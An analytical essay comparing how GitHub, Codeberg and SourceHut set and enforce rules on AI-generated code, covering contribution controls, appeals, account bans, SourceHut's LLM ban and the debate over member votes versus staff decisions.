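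In June GitHub also let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. By the end of the month, projects could restrict who may open issues too, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). In the magazine's view, maintainers' response to the earlier settings had encouraged GitHub to go further.

Users had asked GitHub to make pull requests optional long before LLMs were the reason. CodeRabbit's *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request* quotes a 2021 request from someone who wanted to share code without having to maintain it. GitHub took about five years to add the setting, though it already offered one for issues and wikis. The request had support, but GitHub decided when to act on it.

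None of these settings distinguishes generated patches from handwritten ones. A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators also keeps out a student who has carefully fixed a bug by hand. According to the headline of Heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*, GitHub took these steps "without clearly naming the problem". The omission is understandable because GitHub sells one of the tools involved, but it also made the settings useful to projects that refuse contributions for other reasons.

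### AI-generated projects and GitHub's interest in them

GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies have no rule against software written mostly or entirely by AI. GitHub forbids spam, fake accounts and excessive automated activity, whatever code a repository contains. A person must open each account. That person may also have one free machine account for automated tasks and is responsible for what it does.

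The agent-written backup program from the earlier example could therefore stay on GitHub. If it put undue strain on the servers, GitHub could delete it after giving notice. This is close to the resource limit that some of Codeberg's critics preferred to a ban. GitHub leaves the copyright question to users, who have to find out for themselves whether code from its AI tools needs somebody else's licence.

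GitHub has a commercial interest in this policy, because a host that charges for an AI tool by use has little reason to forbid customers to publish what the tool produces. Copilot costs individuals $10 or $39 a month and companies $19 or $39 per user, according to Panto's *GitHub statistics*, and GitHub moved the paid plans to usage-based billing in June 2026. In August GitHub (2026) announced that it was reopening sign-ups for its business plans.

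GitHub also profits from the code as training material. Under its Terms, a company with at least 700 million monthly users that collects public content from GitHub for commercial AI must let GitHub collect public data from the company's services in return.

AI brings GitHub costs as well as revenue. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on the site, presents record numbers of changes and uploads as a success for developers who build with AI agents. GitHub has to store and process all of them, and a free account with a busy agent may cost it more than it brings in. GitHub may also have reasons other than money for allowing AI projects. It has long described itself as a home for all developers, and a ban would require it to judge who or what wrote the code on a site with more than 500 million projects.

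### Appeals, reports and missing pull requests

A user who thinks GitHub was wrong to remove a project or suspend an account has six months to appeal. GitHub says humans decide all appeals. If the employee who made the original decision would reject the appeal, a colleague reviews it independently. Users who accept that they broke a rule can instead ask for reinstatement after fixing the problem. People in the European Union may also be able to take the dispute to an outside body under the Digital Services Act.

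The procedure is good as written, and GitHub has also reversed decisions in practice. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the music industry, and later restored it. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* notes that the program is still on GitHub. But youtube-dl was famous, so the case is weak evidence of what happens to an unknown account.

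Some developers complained in 2026 that unknown accounts fared much worse. TheBlueMatt (2026) wrote in *Migrating Off GitHub* that at least three or four people had opened new GitHub accounts and sent legitimate pull requests, written with some help from AI, to the Lightning Development Kit, a toolkit for Bitcoin payments. GitHub immediately banned them, and their pull requests vanished from the project's repository, along with the code.

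This seems to conflict with the Terms, in which GitHub promises not to delete people's contributions to others' repositories when their accounts close. The promise appears in a section on cancellation and termination, so GitHub could argue that it doesn't cover suspensions. GitHub may also have hidden the pull requests instead of deleting them, in which case a successful appeal could restore them. In the meantime, LDK had lost access to code it wanted to review.

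The appeals process is a poor fit for this situation. The banned newcomers were in the best position to appeal, but someone who opened an account just to send one patch may not bother. LDK's maintainers had a stronger interest in getting the code back, but the restriction was on other people's accounts. GitHub itself warned, when it argued against automatic bans for copyright complaints, that suspending a developer can hurt every open-source project that person maintains.

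GitHub also barred LDK's whole organisation from GitHub Actions, its CI/CD service, while LDK was preparing a release. It cited violations of the Terms but didn't say which ones, and TheBlueMatt could not get an explanation even through a large corporate account. The appeal form asks for information that shows why the decision was wrong, so it is hard to write a convincing appeal without an explanation. The Terms do allow GitHub to suspend anyone "with or without cause, with or without notice".

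These are one developer's accounts of a few cases, and GitHub may have had reasons it didn't share. TheBlueMatt partly excused the company because it was struggling with heavy traffic from AI agents. New accounts that immediately send AI-assisted code probably look a lot like spam. Still, the complaints are specific enough to show a weakness. When a ban removes a pull request, the project can't tell whether GitHub correctly banned a spammer or mistakenly banned a newcomer.

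GitHub's transparency reports don't show how common such mistakes are. They are most informative about copyright and government requests. For example, TorrentFreak found in them that GitHub received 645 complaints in 2025 about tools for getting around copy protection, 41 per cent more than a year earlier. GitHub also publishes data on appeals and reinstatements, and Tucker (2026) announced newer figures in September in *Developer policy update*. But counts of appeals leave out people who never appeal. It would be more useful to know how many open pull requests disappear when GitHub suspends their authors, and how many return.

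LDK decided to move its work to its own server running Forgejo, the software behind Codeberg, and to leave a copy on GitHub so that people could still find it. TheBlueMatt suggested that Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, do the same. Its developers were divided. Some were tired of outages and bans, while others pointed out that somebody would have to pay for and maintain a server. One developer set up a read-only copy of Bitcoin Core on Forgejo that updated every hour, in case GitHub banned the project.

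Another was open to moving to GitLab, a commercial competitor, but accepted that the project might have to move again if GitLab changed its terms. It is sensible to expect this of almost any company. ConductAtlas' *Policies may be updated over time* found clauses allowing such changes on 284 of the 343 platforms it tracks, or 83 per cent, so GitHub is typical in reserving this right. The figure doesn't show how many of those companies publish drafts and take comments first, and GitLab may give its users more or less say than GitHub does.

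## How a member vote compares with a staff or company decision

SourceHut, a small code host, adopted an AI rule five weeks after Codeberg's vote ended. Its staff discussed the idea with users, then decided themselves. They chose a much stricter rule than Codeberg's, but were more lenient with existing projects and published their interpretation of the rule before it took effect.

### SourceHut's decision

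SourceHut had been considering limits on LLMs for some time when Codeberg announced its ban. It raised the question in a public thread in August 2026 and announced its decision on 27 August. SourceHut said that its staff had made the decision, reported strong support for restrictions, and linked to the thread so that others could read both sides. Nobody counted the responses, so the level of support is the staff's reading of a discussion among people who cared enough to write.

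From 10 September, two weeks after the announcement, SourceHut's terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" and other generative AI. The ban on content written with these tools covers emails and bug reports as well as code, so a developer who writes every line of code by hand but has an LLM polish a bug report breaks the rule. The terms also prohibit software with generative AI features, even if a person wrote all of it. Codeberg's clause would not affect either case.

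The word "original" allows for mirrors. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, and SourceHut wanted people to be able to keep copies of the kernel there. Kernel developers can also prepare patches on SourceHut, but the Linux project could not use it as its main host.

Developers may still use an LLM privately to review their work or look for security holes, though SourceHut discourages it. If an LLM finds a bug and suggests a three-line fix, the developer may read the explanation and write a different fix but may not paste in the suggestion, although usually only the developer will know which they did.

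SourceHut relies on users to be honest about AI use, as it does with payments. Users choose a price they can afford, and those who say they need free service get it without having to prove it. SourceHut won't run detection tools or search for hidden AI use, but it will suspend people it catches lying. DeVault (2022), in *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, wrote that SourceHut had only ever banned two people, not counting spammers and similar abusers. That makes its promise of light enforcement believable, although the figure is from long before the AI rule.

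SourceHut lets projects that used AI in the past stay if they stop, so developers can comply from the first day. In the earlier example, an LLM wrote 25,000 of a map library's 40,000 lines. The owner could keep those lines on SourceHut but would have to write the next patch without an LLM. On Codeberg, the owner can probably keep using an LLM because of the library's long history. Stopping wouldn't make the library comply with Codeberg's clause, though, because it would still "mostly consist" of generated code until someone had rewritten a good part of it.

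Owners who want to keep using AI have to leave SourceHut, but there is no fixed deadline. The staff offer to help them move and recommend Forgejo and GitHub as alternatives. They are open to exceptions, and they promised to act against anyone who harasses developers over past AI use.

SourceHut cited wasted build time and outages, but called its case mainly political and ethical, with the climate as the biggest concern. It conceded that LLMs find real bugs. Its political and ethical reasons fit a strict rule, because an objection to the technology itself applies even to a small generated patch, and a developer can't resolve that objection by using less disk space.

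Even with the strict rule, some users were unsure what was allowed. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes using LLMs for routine programming, proofreading and planning migrations. Some of these uses were still allowed, but Hårek did not want to check before every upload whether it followed the rule, and left after years of recommending the site. Hårek had also missed the August announcement after falling behind on reading blogs. According to DeVault's 2022 post, SourceHut has to notify all users of changed terms, so either no email reached Hårek in time or it was easy to overlook.

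### Three hosts side by side

| | Codeberg | SourceHut | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Active members, by simple majority | Staff | Company staff |
| Who is consulted | Members, on a finished text | Users, before the decision | Anyone, on a published draft |
| Notice to users | Banner and announcement after the vote | Two weeks | 30 days for material changes |
| Precision of the rule | "Mostly" generated projects, with no measure | Any generated original content, with exceptions | No ban on generated code; projects may not put "undue strain" on servers |
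| Appeal | None named in the clause or guidelines | Ask staff for an exception | Within six months, decided by a person |
| Reversal | New vote, at the yearly assembly or one that 100 members demand | Staff can reverse it at any time | Company can reverse it at any time |
| What a user who disagrees can do | Join and vote, or move to another Forgejo site | Write to staff, or export the data and leave | Comment, appeal a removal, or leave |

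The main difference in how SourceHut and Codeberg gave notice was whom they told. SourceHut's new terms took effect about three weeks after its public discussion. If マリウス dates Codeberg's AI clause correctly, the clause was public for up to 25 days before it appeared in the Terms, so Codeberg's users had as much time as SourceHut's, but nobody pointed them to the text.

GitHub has the best appeals procedure on paper. Users can appeal even when GitHub declines to act, so a maintainer who reports an abusive account can ask GitHub to reconsider if it does nothing. Codeberg and SourceHut would struggle to staff anything similar, but with little effort they could name a contact and have a second person review each removal.

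Holding a vote made little difference to the hosts' positions on AI training. Codeberg's members voted against using projects to train AI, and SourceHut's staff had already taken a similar position without a vote. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) cited terms that let people collect public data automatically for archives or open-access research. GitHub, which sells an AI tool, made training on Copilot data the default for individual users. Three hosts are too few to prove much, but how each one earns its money seems to explain its decision better than whether its users can vote.

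### Ronacher's argument for predictability

Armin Ronacher wrote his criticism two days after Codeberg's ballot closed. He starts from the view that a code host is infrastructure. A developer who moves a project there also moves its bug reports, automated tests and contributors, and all of them depend on the site's rules staying much the same. Ronacher argues that a vote can't show whether a decision is good, and that a majority can decide that some of the people who rely on the site "no longer belong". He therefore puts predictability and neutrality ahead of democracy.

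Ronacher expects "the center" to leave Codeberg, by which he seems to mean developers who care about free software and also use LLMs. If he is right, the next electorate would be more hostile to AI than the last, because members who leave can't vote for a milder rule. That could lead more people to leave. Ronacher still wants GitHub to have real competition, and would like some of it to come from associations.

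An anonymous Slashdot reader made a similar argument in response to Posch's report. The reader wrote that an arbitrary rule at GitHub would cause an outcry because it has so many users, whereas a small host could ban every project with an "e" in its name if its few voters disliked the letter. Someone who had left GitHub for Codeberg and used an LLM would now have to move again, perhaps to another small host with the same weakness.

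Another reader replied that GitHub also removes projects, such as emulators of old games consoles. Others responded by listing more than a dozen emulators on the site. The list shows that GitHub has no general ban on emulators, but not how many it has removed.

GitHub has said it prefers to keep code online. When it proposed its deepfake rule in 2024, it argued that sharing code always has some educational value and that removing code takes useful information away from the public. That position is close to the neutrality Ronacher wants, but GitHub can abandon it at any time. The developer of DeepFaceLab had removed the links GitHub objected to, but wrote in GitHub's public thread on the rule that there was no guarantee the project would survive another year of new policies.

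GitHub's policy on AI-written code is therefore predictable, because banning such code would hurt the company's business, but its treatment of a single developer with an unusual project or a new account is much less so. Stories about arbitrary account bans were one of マリウス's reasons for leaving GitHub. A few months later, マリウス planned to leave Codeberg too, because it had changed its terms without giving ordinary users a say. A developer with Ronacher's priorities has reason to worry about both sites.

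### What Codeberg's bylaws protect

Codeberg's bylaws work somewhat like a constitution. Suppose a member proposed banning projects with the letter "e" in their names. A simple majority could approve the rule, and the Presidium would have to carry it out. Opponents could object that § 2 of the bylaws commits the association to promoting free software, and that excluding software over its name works against that purpose. They would have a decent case, since nobody could explain how the rule promoted free software.

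Opponents of the AI ban have a harder case to make, because supporters can say it protects the association's purpose by saving money for better-maintained projects and keeping out code with doubtful licences. Section 2 states a goal and lets the association choose how to pursue it, so it gives users little protection from rules that are controversial but not absurd.

Codeberg's bylaws protect membership more strongly than projects. To expel a member, the Presidium needs an important reason and a two-thirds majority, and it must give the member two weeks to respond to the accusations. The bylaws don't give project owners a comparable hearing before moderators remove their projects. Someone could therefore lose every project on the site but remain an active member, paying dues and voting at every assembly.

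A minority of members can also force a second vote. This is useful when the first result was close or the proposal was badly worded, but a minority of 29 per cent may lose again by the same margin.

Rights that still apply after a vote would better protect the minority that lost it. Codeberg could let existing projects stay if they follow a new rule from then on, as SourceHut did. It could also give project owners two weeks to respond before a removal, as members get before expulsion. With few removals, neither would be much work.

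None of the three hosts gives users a firm guarantee of this kind. SourceHut's lenience towards old projects is only a promise by its current staff, and GitHub can suspend anyone without giving a reason. But Codeberg's members could add such rights to their bylaws, while SourceHut and GitHub users can only ask for them.

### The replies to Ronacher

The most common defence of Codeberg is that a community may choose what its donations pay for. Codeberg told its members in late 2025 that it depends on volunteers, donors and members who share its mission, and people who give money to support free software have a right to a say in how the association spends it. This is a strong argument for refusing the agent-written backup program with its nightly releases. It gives little reason to refuse a 150-line script that costs almost nothing to store, and it would equally justify refusing a large handmade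 project. SourceHut's users normally pay for their accounts, so their projects depend less on other people's generosity, yet its rule is stricter. The money argument supports a limit on costs, but both hosts went further because they also object to LLMs.

Defenders also point out that Codeberg has always limited what it hosts, so anyone who had read its Terms would not have expected a neutral host for all software. Codeberg rejects licences that forbid commercial use. It allows private repositories only for things that free software projects need and for small personal items such as notes or a journal, and users may not treat them as a personal cloud.

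This reply doesn't answer Ronacher's complaint, because he asks for neutrality among open-source projects. The older limits mostly concerned a repository's licence and purpose, and developers could check them before moving to Codeberg. The new limit concerns how somebody wrote the code, and it also applies to people who moved before the Terms mentioned this. The reply works better for newcomers. The founder of the *Haskell on Codeberg* group warned others about the AI policy in the invitation, so Haskell developers could consider it before deciding.

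A user who dislikes the rule can join the association and vote, which is an advantage over GitHub, where even paying customers have no vote. But Codeberg tells visitors that membership is "entirely optional", so many users will think of joining only after a rule has affected them. They can then vote on the next decision, but one vote among roughly a thousand hardly matters unless members are more evenly divided than 71 to 29.

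The last reply is that people can run the software themselves. One Slashdot reader who runs Forgejo on cheap hardware estimated that a suitable rented server costs €3 a month, plus at least €3 for a second machine for automated tests. That comes to about €72 a year, three times the minimum dues for a voting member of Codeberg. The owner also has to install updates, make backups and keep crawlers out, and strangers are less likely to find the project there.

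Being able to leave easily may still be the best protection a minority has. It limits the harm from a bad rule, whether a majority or a company made it, though it doesn't make the rule fair. A developer who leaves Codeberg can use the same software elsewhere and keep most of the project's history. SourceHut's software is also free, and its export tool transfers data to another SourceHut site with little loss. GitHub's is proprietary, so people who leave can take their code but have to learn a different system.

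### Judging the procedure apart from the result

People tend to praise or criticize the voting process depending on whether they like the ban. Suppose Codeberg's members had instead voted 358 to 144 to sell AI companies fast access to every public project, with the text final before the assembly and users learning of it from a banner. Many supporters of the July vote would say that members had too little chance to change the wording and that users should have heard earlier. Those complaints are just as valid when the result is a ban.

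By the same standard, critics of the ban should accept the parts of the procedure that worked. The body with the authority to decide made the decision, about half of eligible voters took part, and the margin was wide. Few of the critics would have called the vote illegitimate if the same people had rejected the ban by that margin.

SourceHut's users could object while the staff were still undecided, and they received a text with examples and a way to comply. That text is better drafted than Codeberg's, whatever one thinks of its aim. But no user could have overruled the staff if the staff had ignored every comment.

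A vote shows whether the people who pay for a service are willing to support a rule, though Ronacher is right that it can't show whether the rule is good. That support matters at Codeberg because volunteers and donors keep the site running. If most of them thought their money went to projects they despised, some would stop giving. GitHub learns something similar from its sales, and SourceHut from its subscriptions, though neither can easily tell which rule made a customer leave.

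Staff can correct a flawed policy at any time, whereas a correction to Codeberg's AI clause has to wait for an assembly, even if everyone agrees on it. In practice, staff are not always faster. Mastodon's first terms of service, from July 2025, drew complaints about forced arbitration, which requires users to settle disputes outside the courts, and Kollmann announced the replacement about a year later.

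### Which rules suit a vote

A member vote suits questions about what a host is for, such as whether donations should pay to host software that nobody has read. More data on disk use would not settle that question. The members have to accept the result and keep paying for it. Such questions come up rarely enough for a yearly assembly to handle, and they justify a ballot with several options.

Storage limits are better left to staff, who know how much the servers can handle and need to adjust the limits when hardware prices jump. Codeberg's administrators already set such limits, and GitHub's rule against "undue strain" works the same way, with notice before a deletion. Staff also need to decide on malware and spam, since a host can't leave a harmful program online until the next assembly. In both cases, the developer should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision.

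A company decision is tolerable for most of GitHub's rules if users get a long comment period and a working appeal. It is least suitable when the company profits from the decision, as with training AI on what customers type. A binding user vote would be most valuable in those cases, but GitHub has the least reason to offer one then, so data protection laws are a more realistic check.

Codeberg's AI rule involves both a question about Codeberg's purpose and many practical details, so neither members nor staff should have settled all of it alone. Moderators could have written the guidelines in May, with examples such as an old library or a small script, and asked all users for comments. Members could then have voted on the principle with the guidelines attached. Moderators could have kept revising the examples after the vote, as long as the Terms said which changes needed another one.
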